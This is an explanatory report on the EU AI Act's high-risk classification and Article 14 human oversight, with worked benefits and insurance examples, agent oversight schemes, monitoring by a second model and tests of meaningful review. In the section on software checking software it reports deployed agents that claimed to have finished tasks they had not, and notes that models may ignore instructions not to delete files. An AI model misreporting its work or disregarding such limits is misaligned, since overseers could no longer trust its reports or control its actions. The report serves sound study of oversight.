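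The association also asks the Commission to classify models by the substance of the risk they assess, whatever the legal form of the insurance product. It presumably hopes this would narrow the class. But someone could use the same principle to argue that claims software belongs in the class, on the grounds that refusing to pay for treatment is in substance a denial of cover.

The list in Annex III can change without a new law. The European Commission must review it every year and, if certain conditions are met, may add a use case through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself under powers in the AI Act. If evidence showed that automated refusals were harming privately insured patients, the Commission could later bring claims software under Article 14.

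### Features that make a helpdesk system high-risk

A company can make an ordinary customer helpline high-risk by adding software that judges callers' emotions from the tone, pitch and volume of their voices. The European Commission lists such call-centre software as high-risk under point 1(c), even if its purpose is harmless, such as compiling satisfaction statistics or passing angry callers to a human agent. It does not matter whether the system can identify the caller.

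Typed text is not biometric data, so a chatbot that infers from a customer's words that they are furious, and transfers them to an agent, falls outside point 1(c). However, the draft treats emotion recognition from keystrokes as biometric. A company that wants to get frustrated customers to a person faster can therefore avoid the high-risk rules by analysing what they write rather than how they type. On the phone, it could let them ask for an agent.

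Point 5(d) is unlikely to affect a commercial helpdesk, but it covers some public and medical ones. Software that listens to waiting emergency calls and alerts a call-taker to a life-threatening one is high-risk, even though the call-taker decides what to do. So is a crisis chatbot for emergency mental health services that assesses how urgently a person needs help. Point 5(d) does not cover software that only transcribes poor-quality emergency calls, or software that books medical appointments.

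A system's risk class can also depend on how the vendor describes it. If a vendor sells a general assistant as suitable for any customer process and its materials do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples promote them. A deployer can also change the intended purpose. An insurer does so if it uses a general assistant that was not classed as high-risk to assess life insurance applicants, and it may then take on the provider's duties.

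### Software that assigns work to staff or monitors them

Article 14 covers software that measures the performance of the insurer's claims handlers, but it may not cover the software that refuses the physiotherapy bill. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers systems that make decisions affecting the terms of work, promotion or dismissal; allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits; or monitor or evaluate performance and behaviour.

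Whether point 4(b) covers a helpdesk's call router depends on how it assigns calls. A router that sends the next call to whoever is free, or tax questions to staff with the required accreditation, uses neutral criteria and is not covered. A router that gives the difficult or lucrative calls to agents with high customer ratings is covered. The European Commission counts punctuality, performance ratings and responsiveness to customer requests as relevant behaviour, because interesting work can lead to promotion and repetitive work can prevent it. Neutral criteria also must not serve as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity, so a helpdesk that routes calls by language should make sure it relies on the skill the call needs and not on the agent's origin.

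Small operational decisions, such as when an agent takes lunch within a shift, do not affect the terms of work. However, using AI to monitor workers' performance is high-risk whether or not it affects pay or hours. Performance includes the number of tasks completed, the speed of work and feedback scores. AI software that grades every call, or ranks claims handlers by how quickly they close files, is therefore high-risk. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons, so software that infers agents' own emotions from their voices is usually illegal.

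Article 14 does not cover tools that help staff without reporting on them. For example, software that warns a claims handler that a letter is about to go to the wrong patient is not covered if only the handler sees the warning and the software is not designed to make them work faster. Software that keeps records only to meet a legal duty is also not covered, as long as the employer does not use it to evaluate staff.

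These rules also affect how an organisation can check its reviewers. Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether caseworkers confirm proposed refusals without reading them. An AI system that rates each caseworker's diligence would probably be high-risk under point 4(b), so it would need its own human oversight. The European Commission says a system can be exempt if it looks for unusual patterns in completed eligibility checks, without evaluating staff or proposing outcomes in live cases. The office could also calculate each caseworker's override rate with an ordinary spreadsheet, which is not an AI system. Data protection and employment law would still apply.

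### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) allows a provider to exempt a system that is on the list but does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, for example by making a finished report clearer.
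- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files or searching them.

The European Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions for exemption narrowly, because the exemption removes protection for fundamental rights. A system that files an applicant's payslips in a folder marked "income" can be exempt, but one that labels them as useful or less useful is judging the evidence and cannot rely on the first condition. A recommendation on an individual case never counts as merely preparatory.

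Software that translates a foreign-language benefits application is exempt because translation is unavoidable but does not decide eligibility. Software that summarises medical reports for a caseworker is also exempt if it only summarises and the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The European Commission also exempts software that transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant if the caseworker was present and can check the summary.

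This treatment of summaries depends on somebody reading the originals. If a summary of the cleaner's file gives March income as €1,640 and omits the words "back pay", a caseworker who reads only the summary will make the same mistake as the eligibility software. Many offices would buy a summariser so that caseworkers can stop reading long files. Yet the exemption removes the provider's duties under Article 14 and the deployer's under Article 26. An office that tells caseworkers to decide from summaries alone is arguably using the software for a different purpose from the one that qualified it for the exemption. That argument would be easier to make if the provider's instructions clearly required caseworkers to read the reports.

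A system on the list loses the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. A summariser that also rated how trustworthy the applicant seemed would therefore be high-risk, even if its other tasks were minor. Sorting applicants by age is not necessarily profiling, since it may not involve any prediction or judgement. Profiling alone does not put a system on the list, so a private insurer's claims tool that profiles patients is high-risk only if it also has a listed purpose, such as assessing their insurance risk.

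The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Under the draft, it must document its reasons before the system reaches the market and register the system in the EU database, where a deployer can check the entry before buying. Market surveillance authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

### Why adding a reviewer or splitting the system does not help

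Human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so a provider cannot take eligibility software out of that class by requiring a caseworker to confirm each proposal. If it could, a promise of human review would remove the system from Article 14, and nothing in the Act would then require the review to be effective. The promise would be easiest to make for a provider whose customers never intended to give reviewers any time.

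Human involvement can still be evidence that a task is narrow. The caseworker's duty to read the medical reports helps show that the summariser does not influence the decision. Software that recommended a refusal would not be exempt even if the caseworker had the same duty, because a recommendation concerns the substance of the case.

Splitting the software into parts does not avoid the high-risk classification either. Suppose a vendor sells the benefits office one module that extracts income figures from payslips, another that compares them with the €1,500 limit, and another that drafts the letter. The extraction module might be exempt on its own. But if the modules together materially influence whether the applicant gets housing support, the European Commission assesses them as a single high-risk system. It applies the same approach to AI agents that work together through a series of linked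 actions, as a growing share of office automation does.

A function can remain exempt if it is separate and its outputs do not materially influence the examination of a case. A translation tool that caseworkers open when they need it would probably qualify. The tool would be much harder to call separate if the office connected it to the eligibility software, so that the translated text went straight into the assessment. An office that combines products from several vendors could therefore create a high-risk system that none of them sold. The office might then be the provider as well as the deployer, and have to design the oversight measures itself.

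### Systems already in service

Systems on the market or in service before the high-risk rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. For Annex III systems, the cut-off is now 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 in the original Act. The European Commission's draft guidelines are inconsistent about this date. The chapter on timing gives 2 August 2026, directly after a paragraph that notes the postponement, while the chapter on Annex III refers to the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply.

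The definition of a significant change will matter a great deal for AI products. For banks' credit-scoring software, the European Commission points to the definition of a material change in the banking rules that already govern the models banks use to calculate their capital. Other cases will need judgement. Replacing the model that assesses eligibility would probably be a significant change. Retraining the same model on more recent applications is somewhere in between that and new colours on the caseworker's screen, which would hardly be significant.

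The exemption gives deployers a reason to keep old software, even software that is hard to oversee. A life insurer that wanted to give its reviewers a better screen might hesitate if its lawyers thought the redesign could bring the whole system under the high-risk rules. But the insurer may not be able to avoid change for long. If its software depends on another company's language model and that company withdraws it, the insurer will have to accept a replacement or stop using the software.

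## The forms human oversight can take

Article 14 leaves the form of oversight open. Each form the benefits office could choose would catch some of its software's mistakes and miss others.

### In, on and above the loop

The most common terms come from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group appointed by the Commission presented in April 2019. The guidelines name three approaches: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. The Commission defines them in a policy paper from the same day, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

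A human in the loop intervenes in every decision cycle, which the Commission thought was often neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitor it once it runs. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic, social and legal effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it in a particular situation. This person may also set how much discretion staff have.

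An office can have three forms of human oversight at once. A caseworker who confirms each refusal is in the loop, a supervisor who watches the refusal rate is on the loop, and a head of department who decides that the software may handle housing support but not emergency shelter is in command.

Some later writers describe the third person as "over" the loop. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this person sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The book rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, and recommends reserving it for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. The Commission's 2019 rule of thumb is that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. An office that moves its caseworkers from confirming refusals to watching a dashboard should therefore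 use some of the time it saves for testing.

### One refusal under five working arrangements

Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 applications a month. The software proposes to refuse 200, including 20 that it wrongly marks for refusal because it counts back pay as regular income. The table shows what happens to the cleaner's application, which is one of those 20, under five common oversight arrangements.

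| Arrangement | Who sees the cleaner's file, and when | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before effect | A caseworker, before the letter goes out | Mistakes visible in the file | Faults spread thinly over many caseworkers |
| Referral of uncertain cases | A caseworker, if a rule selects the file | Cases that the rule treats as doubtful | Confident mistakes |
| Random sampling | A checker, with a 5% chance, after the letter | Frequent faults, in grants and refusals | Most individual mistakes |
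| Review on appeal | A caseworker, weeks later, if the cleaner appeals | Refusals that applicants contest | Wrong grants and uncontested refusals |
| Live monitoring with a stop control | Nobody; a supervisor sees the totals | Sudden changes | Single mistakes and steady faults |

If a caseworker must approve each refusal before it takes effect, one who opens the March payslip will see that the €900 was back pay and grant the application. But if ten caseworkers share the refusals, each will see about two such mistakes a month and may correct both without realising that the software has a fault.

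How well referral works depends on the rule that selects the cases. The software may assign high confidence to the cleaner's refusal, because its arithmetic is correct once it has misread the €900, and a rule based on confidence would then not refer the case. A rule that refers every income within 10% of the €1,500 limit would narrowly catch it, since the range ends at €1,650 and the software calculated €1,640. If the back pay had been €920, the cleaner would have been outside that range. A rule that refers sudden jumps in income would catch both cases, but only if someone had thought to include it.

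Random sampling is better at finding faults than at protecting individuals. If a checker reads 50 of the 1,000 files, the cleaner's file has a 5% chance of being read. The sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20 back-pay mistakes in a single month, and roughly a 95% chance over three months. Drawing all 50 files from the 200 refusals would raise the cleaner's chance to 25%, but nobody would then check the grants.

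Review on appeal uses what the applicant knows. The cleaner knows what the €900 was, but this helps only if the cleaner learns from the letter that the €900 decided the case, and then objects. Appeals rarely bring mistaken payments to a reviewer, because the people who receive them rarely appeal.

A supervisor watching the totals would probably not notice the fault in an ordinary month, since 200 refusals instead of 180 looks like normal variation. If refusals jumped to 300 after a wage settlement, the supervisor could stop the letters and look for the cause.

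*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for effective oversight, distinguishes real-time, scheduled and conditional interventions. Referral and appeal are conditional, so referral misses errors in cases the software does not flag as uncertain, and appeal misses errors that applicants do not contest. An office can cover some of these gaps by combining arrangements, such as having a person approve refusals and check a sample of grants, although the arrangements differ widely in cost.

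### People who are necessary and people who can correct

It can be hard to tell from the screen whether a person is in the loop or on it. Suppose one version of the benefits software holds each refusal until a caseworker clicks "confirm", and another sends it after 24 hours unless a caseworker clicks "stop". The caseworker reads the same file in both, but if the caseworker is off sick, only the second version sends the refusal.

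Baum and Laux (2026) base their taxonomy in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* on this difference. A person has a constitutive role, like a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without them. A person has a corrective role, like a switch, if the process runs by default but they can prevent, change or override its output. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind, not just in degree, between levels 5 and 6 of an older scale of automation. Level 5 requires the person's approval, while level 6 gives them a limited time to veto.

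A mandatory sign-off remains a gate even when it becomes routine. A person's role also depends on the type of decision. If caseworkers must confirm refusals but grants go out automatically, no refusal can be issued without them, while they can at most correct a grant afterwards.

Baum and Laux distinguish three corrective roles by timing. In the synchronous role, a person can intervene before a decision takes effect, which includes checking a batch of letters held overnight. In the asynchronous role, the person periodically reviews past decisions and changes how the system will handle later ones. In the anticipatory role, the person sets limits before the system acts and revises them based on the results. Review on appeal does not fit neatly into any of these roles, because it comes after the decision takes effect but changes that same decision.

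### Which role Article 14 describes

Baum and Laux argue that human oversight, including the kind Article 14 requires, is a corrective role in which a person monitors a process and intervenes from outside. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to do this in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. The abilities listed in Article 14(4) fit this account well because none requires the system to wait for the overseer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failed oversight, similarly interprets Article 14 as requiring a person who is able to override, not merely one who is present.

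On this reading, a caseworker who has to click "confirm" is part of the process, but clicking does not make them an overseer. Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with the data protection rule on decisions based solely on automated processing, whose wording concerns whether a person took part. Perfunctory approval can satisfy that wording while protecting nobody. They conclude that well-prepared monitoring may protect people better.

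Article 14(5) fits the argument less well, because the two people who must confirm a biometric identification are necessary to the decision. Article 14 therefore uses both roles, and the argument works best for paragraphs 1 to 4. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they warn that someone who runs a process may lack the distance to judge it. They propose having someone else review the overall pattern and showing approvers where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

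In the benefits office example, monitoring can prevent more wrong refusals than approval by caseworkers. If caseworkers confirm refusals within seconds and catch two of the 20 back-pay mistakes each month, 216 people a year are wrongly refused. A monitoring team that finds the fault and has it fixed after two months lets 40 wrong refusals through. But this compares good monitoring with poor approval. Caseworkers who read the files and caught 18 of the 20 mistakes each month would let only 24 through in a year. The example supports Baum and Laux's claim, but it does not show that monitoring is generally better.

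The main objection to monitoring is that it leaves individual errors uncorrected. Baum and Laux themselves say that periodic review targets the system's future behaviour, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a similar point, that people over the loop see individual harm late. If the cleaner loses a flat in April, a software fix in May does not help. The office could search its logs for refusals that followed a jump in income and reopen all 40, which would restore the money but perhaps not the flat. A mistake that affects only one applicant may never show up as a pattern. Monitoring alone is therefore a poor choice for decisions that can do serious harm before anyone reviews them.

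### What AI agents change

An AI agent pursues a goal by planning and carrying out many linked actions, often using other software. An agent handling a benefits claim might read the application, query the population register, write to the employer, calculate the income, draft the letter and close the file.

Having a person approve every action would take longer than deciding the applications without the agent. If the agent takes 30 actions per application, the office's 1,000 applications a month produce 30,000 actions, and checking them at one minute each would take 500 hours. Caseworkers who need 12 minutes to decide an application unaided would finish all 1,000 in 200 hours. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. The first claim is doubtful, because the text of the article requires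 *effective* oversight.

Approving only the final letter is quicker, but the caseworker may miss an earlier mistake. If the agent records the €900 as regular wages in its seventh action, the remaining 23 can all be correct, and the caseworker sees a tidy summary with a monthly income of €1,640. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how agents generate intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. The person who uses the agent is often also its overseer, and repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

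Some harms appear only across many actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research-group leader's email. It might decline a student's requests for supervision one after another, each for a defensible reason, until the student has hardly any. Reviewing each message would remove the benefit of the agent, while periodic figures on its overall behaviour would be too coarse to show the problem in time.

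### Limits set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that the person responsible should write down rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions before the agent starts. The agent then works within them and hands over when it meets an escalation condition, such as high uncertainty. Afterwards the person checks the record against these limits and revises them. This supplements intervention during use.

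The benefits office could forbid its agent to stop existing payments. It could also require the agent to pass a file to a caseworker whenever income jumps by more than half or two records conflict. A caseworker would then see the cleaner's application. But if the office had not thought of irregular income, the agent could follow every instruction and still refuse the application. The method can also fail if the software does not implement a rule, the agent breaks the rule, or nobody reads the record.

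The proposal requires that the agent be able to work with the written reasons behind the rules, that people be able to check its actions against them, and that revisions change what it does. Baum and colleagues match these requirements, together with stop and hand-over mechanisms, to four of the five abilities in Article 14(4). They leave out the fifth, awareness of automation bias, which also matters here because an overseer who trusts the agent may skim the record.

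They leave open who must set the limits. Setting them could be part of the deployer's duties under Article 26, but it might also count as a substantial modification under Article 25, which would make the city the provider. They also accept that written limits and inspection records can create an illusion of control, and they doubt that current agents meet the three requirements in any demanding sense. They recommend deferring deployment where effective oversight needs limits set in advance and agents cannot meet the requirements.

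### Oversight chosen action by action

Another proposal, in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), is for the system to determine how much oversight each action needs before taking it, based on the type of action and the circumstances at that moment. For example, a credit decision would need closer oversight than usual if the score fell close to the decision threshold. On the paper's reading, Article 14(4) requires advance approval only where the provider's risk management finds that the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. Irreversible actions are the most likely to meet that condition.

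*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out three tiers. Reading data only has to be logged, medium-risk operations go through an automated check, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need fresh human approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also matches intervention to risk and reversibility, and would relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. To keep approvals from delaying other work, Nannini and colleagues would pause only the actions that depend on the one awaiting a decision. The benefits agent could keep collecting documents for other applications while a caseworker considered the cleaner's refusal.

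Tiers protect people better from dangerous actions than from mistakes in steps that look harmless. Under the three tiers, a caseworker must approve the refusal letter, but the agent's reading of the payslip is only logged. The agent makes its mistake while reading the payslip, so the caseworker has to find it from the letter, much as under ordinary approval before effect, unless the software also shows how the agent classified each payment.

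### Whether these approaches satisfy Article 14

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14(4) presupposes control that is hard to establish over agents, because overseers would have to follow an agent's behaviour in real time and be able to halt or reverse it. An emergency shutdown works only if somebody anticipated the events that should trigger it, and undoing an agent's work requires a safe state to return to. For example, the benefits office can withdraw a refusal, but it cannot take back an email telling the cleaner's employer about the application.

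They also argue that the Act does not clearly require deployers to carry out the oversight measures providers specify. This worry is fair where the instructions for use are vague, but it seems too pessimistic where they are specific, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow them.

An agent that the office could only configure in advance would fail Article 14, because overseers could not override or stop it in use. An agent with clear limits, hand-overs, a readable record and a working stop control would have a much stronger case for compliance, since the abilities in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Its provider would still need evidence that people using these tools notice mistakes.

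That evidence may be hard to produce. According to Nannini and colleagues, no existing enforcement tool can set oversight for each individual action, as they think Article 14 requires. They also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. Paragraph 3 ties oversight measures to the system's autonomy, so greater autonomy is a reason for more oversight. If a provider cannot make effective oversight of a benefits agent possible, it would presumably be barred from supplying the agent for deciding benefits once the rules apply. It could still sell the agent for exempt tasks such as filing.

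### Software that checks other software

Under Article 14, a provider can build a second AI model into the system as one of its oversight measures, but that model cannot be the overseer. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents combines human approval of actions at defined checkpoints with real-time automated monitoring, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

Software is well suited to enforcing limits. Nannini and colleagues point out that telling a language model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction. The restriction has to be enforced outside the model, in its connection to other systems. If the benefits agent has no technical permission to stop payments, it cannot stop them, whatever its output.

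Software can also choose which files people read. Suppose a second model rereads the 200 proposed refusals and flags 30, including 16 of the 20 back-pay mistakes. Caseworkers then have time to read the 30 properly, but the other four mistakes go out unseen. The checking model may miss them for the same reason that the first model made them, particularly if both come from one vendor. The checking model should work from the payslips and payment records, not from the agent's summary. Nannini and colleagues describe tests of deployed agents in which some reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not.

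The overseers therefore have to review the checker's work. The 170 refusals it did not flag contain four mistakes. A caseworker who reads 20 of them at random each month has about a 40% chance of drawing at least one mistake in a given month, and about a 95% chance within six months.

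## What separates meaningful oversight from a formality

Oversight is meaningful when someone can notice a wrong output and has the power, time and reason to change it. It is nominal when a caseworker approves every refusal, reads 20 randomly chosen files a month and has a stop button, but never changes an outcome.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight is meant to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms.

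### What happens when one condition is missing

Suppose a public health fund receives the bill for six weeks of physiotherapy. The fund covers physiotherapy after surgery, and the second page of the doctor's letter mentions a knee operation in May. The fund's software processes only the first page and proposes rejecting the treatment as medically unnecessary. A claims handler checks the proposal before it goes out. If all the conditions for meaningful oversight hold, the handler reads the letter, finds the operation and pays the bill.

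Without enough knowledge, the handler cannot see the mistake. The screen might show the words "not medically necessary" and a confidence of 94%, but not the letter. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know how to avert it. A rough idea of how the software works would probably be enough here, but the handler also needs the letter. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) covers interpreting the output but never mentions the input, which is where this mistake is visible. An explanation from the software might not help, because "No operation found" would accurately describe what it had read. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that a coherent explanation can make a flawed system look legitimate.

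A handler without power may see the letter and spot the mistake, but find that the "disagree" button only sends a comment to the vendor and the refusal goes out anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. People can also lose the power to override while the button still works. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups for different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the result but rarely did. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) adds that the handbook told advisers the system recorded every change, and that a trainer warned them the ministry would check.

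Lack of time has a similar effect. The insurer's 90% savings target leaves the handler 32 seconds per file, which may not be enough to reach the second page. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines knowledge and, in extreme cases, power, rather than as a separate condition. Their self-control condition requires overseers to be able to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. It fails if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

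In claims work, time is worth listing separately because the employer controls it directly and an auditor can estimate it from the logs. Attention is harder to observe, and more time does not guarantee it. A handler who has just confirmed 300 correct proposals may skim the next letter even with ten minutes to read it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore recommends stimulating tasks and more autonomy for overseers.

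A handler who has the knowledge, power and time to intervene may still have a reason to let a wrong decision stand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers and instructs its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The pressure can also be less direct. If confirming a refusal takes one click and overriding it requires a written report, handlers who doubt the refusal may confirm it anyway. Sterz and colleagues note that having to justify decisions can make overseers more careful, but can also discourage them from overriding. Requiring a one-sentence explanation in both cases would remove the imbalance, but would take some time.

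The law covers this last condition, fitting intentions, the least. Sterz and colleagues find little in the AI Act that corresponds to it, because the Act regulates what people do and not why they do it. However, an auditor can examine what causes the intentions, such as bonuses, quotas and the treatment of people who override the system.

### Control over the system as a whole

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what meaningful control requires of the system and everyone responsible for it, not only of the overseer. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but also apply it to self-driving cars and automated decision-making. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

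Tracking means the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would do if the facts were different. The fund's software should propose payment if the physiotherapy was necessary and refusal if it was not.

Software can get most cases right and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, software that checks claims for a standard phrase on the first page may perform well until a doctor words a letter differently.

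Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. At the health fund, the vendor's engineers may know that the software often misses second pages but regard refusals as the fund's responsibility. The head of claims may accept responsibility for refusals but believe that the software reads whole letters. In that case, nobody meets the condition.

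People can also be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases with several people. Responsibility for a missed operation could therefore trace back to the manager who allowed 32 seconds per file while knowing how long the letters were.

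On this account, well-informed limits set in advance can count as meaningful control, even if they are set far from the decision in time or place. But meaningful control does not guarantee good goals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have it under meaningful control. The same could be true of a fund that bought software to pay as little as possible. Meaningful oversight therefore also requires fitting intentions.

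Later work on the theory narrows this gap. Baum and colleagues explain that it distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as closing this file, from more distant ones, such as paying patients what they are owed. A system can track the close reasons perfectly but fail to track the distant ones. They also describe an argument that the system must track the reasons people ought to act on, not just those they do act on.

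### Quasi-automation, moral crumple zones and humanwashing

Ben Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person formally makes but the system's recommendation largely settles. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers a process equivalent to an automated one if the person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to organise oversight accordingly. The Dutch Data Protection Authority quotes Wagner's case of social media moderation, in which badly paid workers had a few seconds for each post. Wagner concluded that their involvement suggested human agency when there was very little.

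Nominal oversight often produces quasi-automation, but a process can also be quasi-automated when nobody claims to oversee it. For example, the fund might describe its handlers as decision-makers who receive advice from software. If they always follow the advice without reading the file, the software's output in effect determines the decision.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations where the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. If a newspaper reports the refused physiotherapy bill, the fund can blame the handler who confirmed the refusal, even if the handler never saw the letter.

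Sterz and colleagues' account of moral responsibility helps explain why this is unfair. They hold that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge and self-control. The handler without the letter lacked the knowledge. A handler who read the letter and could have changed the refusal, but let it stand, is responsible. The EDPS similarly wants investigators to look for the causes of a failure in the alerts, procedures and design before blaming the operator.

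People who lack control may notice it. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash when they had no meaningful choice. This reaction is reasonable, but overseers who feel that their actions make no difference may also stop looking carefully.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises organisations for using "human in the loop" to suggest that their systems are safe without saying what the person does. The term is modelled on "greenwashing". In robotics, the loop is real because information flows from sensors to a controller and commands flow back to the machine. In a claims system, the refusal goes to the patient and does not routinely return. In everyday speech, being kept "in the loop" only means being informed, so a vendor could use the phrase for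 a handler who merely receives copies of refusals.

Wilson and colleagues also draw on Ben Green's argument that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. The data protection rules on solely automated decisions give organisations another reason to mention a human. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. A vague label is a reason to ask, but it does not show that the oversight is bad, because a fund with careful handlers might use the same phrase.

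### The reviewer who agrees 99 times in 100

A handler who reviews 1,000 proposals and overrides ten agrees with the software 99% of the time. Whether this is good work depends on how many of the proposals were wrong.

| Software's error rate | Wrong proposals in 1,000 | Most errors the handler can have caught | Fewest mistaken overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 (100%) | 9 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 |
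| 5% | 50 | 10 (20%) | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 (10%) | 0 |

The share of errors a handler catches cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If a handler overrides 10 of 1,000 proposals and 100 were wrong, the handler caught at most one error in ten. If only 10 were wrong, the handler could have caught them all. The override rate gives no useful minimum, however, because the handler may instead have overridden ten correct proposals and confirmed all ten wrong ones.

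The same problem affects VioGén, software that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which raises the question of how independent their judgement was. The officers could have corrected every wrong recommendation if 5% were wrong, but at most a quarter of them if 20% were.

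A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. A fall from 3% to 1% could mean that the vendor improved the software or that handlers stopped reading letters. Comparing handlers is more informative if the fund distributes files at random, because the proposals each handler sees then contain roughly the same share of errors. If one handler overrides 40 of 1,000 proposals and another overrides five, at least one is probably missing errors or rejecting correct proposals.

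The fund can estimate the error rate by having experienced handlers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the software's proposals. It can also plant errors to measure what share of them handlers catch. Suppose a handler finds 15 of 20 planted errors and correctly overrides ten of 1,000 real proposals. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, the software made roughly 13 real errors and the handler missed about three. Results on such tests vary widely with the task and working conditions.

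### How two authorities turn the conditions into tests

In March 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority published a consultation draft of its guidance for organisations that want human intervention to be substantial enough for a decision not to count as solely automated. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final version followed on 23 July 2025. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists measures for EU institutions, based on the EDPS's 2025 paper. The table matches examples from the Dutch draft and the checklist to the conditions.

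| Condition | Dutch Data Protection Authority | EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can assessors get information that the algorithm lacks? Could they decide without it? | Plain-language reasons for each decision; regular tests without the system |
| Power | May assessors override the outcome, and what obstacles do they face? | Overriding as a stated part of the job; authority to halt the whole system |
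| Time and attention | How long does an assessment usually take? Is there a daily minimum? | A maximum workload per shift; no other tasks during oversight; rotation |
| Reason to act | Does overriding have negative consequences? Whose interests do assessors consider? | No reprisals for halting the system; performance figures that include error detection |

The workload entries show how an ordinary management target can work against oversight. Most claims departments set a minimum number of files per day, whereas the EDPS recommends a maximum. A department could set both, but if the minimum were higher than the maximum, its savings plan would be incompatible with its oversight plan.

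The Dutch Data Protection Authority treats the override rate only as a starting point for further investigation. It also suggests "mystery shopping", where the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether assessors notice. If an algorithm selects people for investigation, the organisation can add randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that assessors cannot assume every file deserves suspicion.

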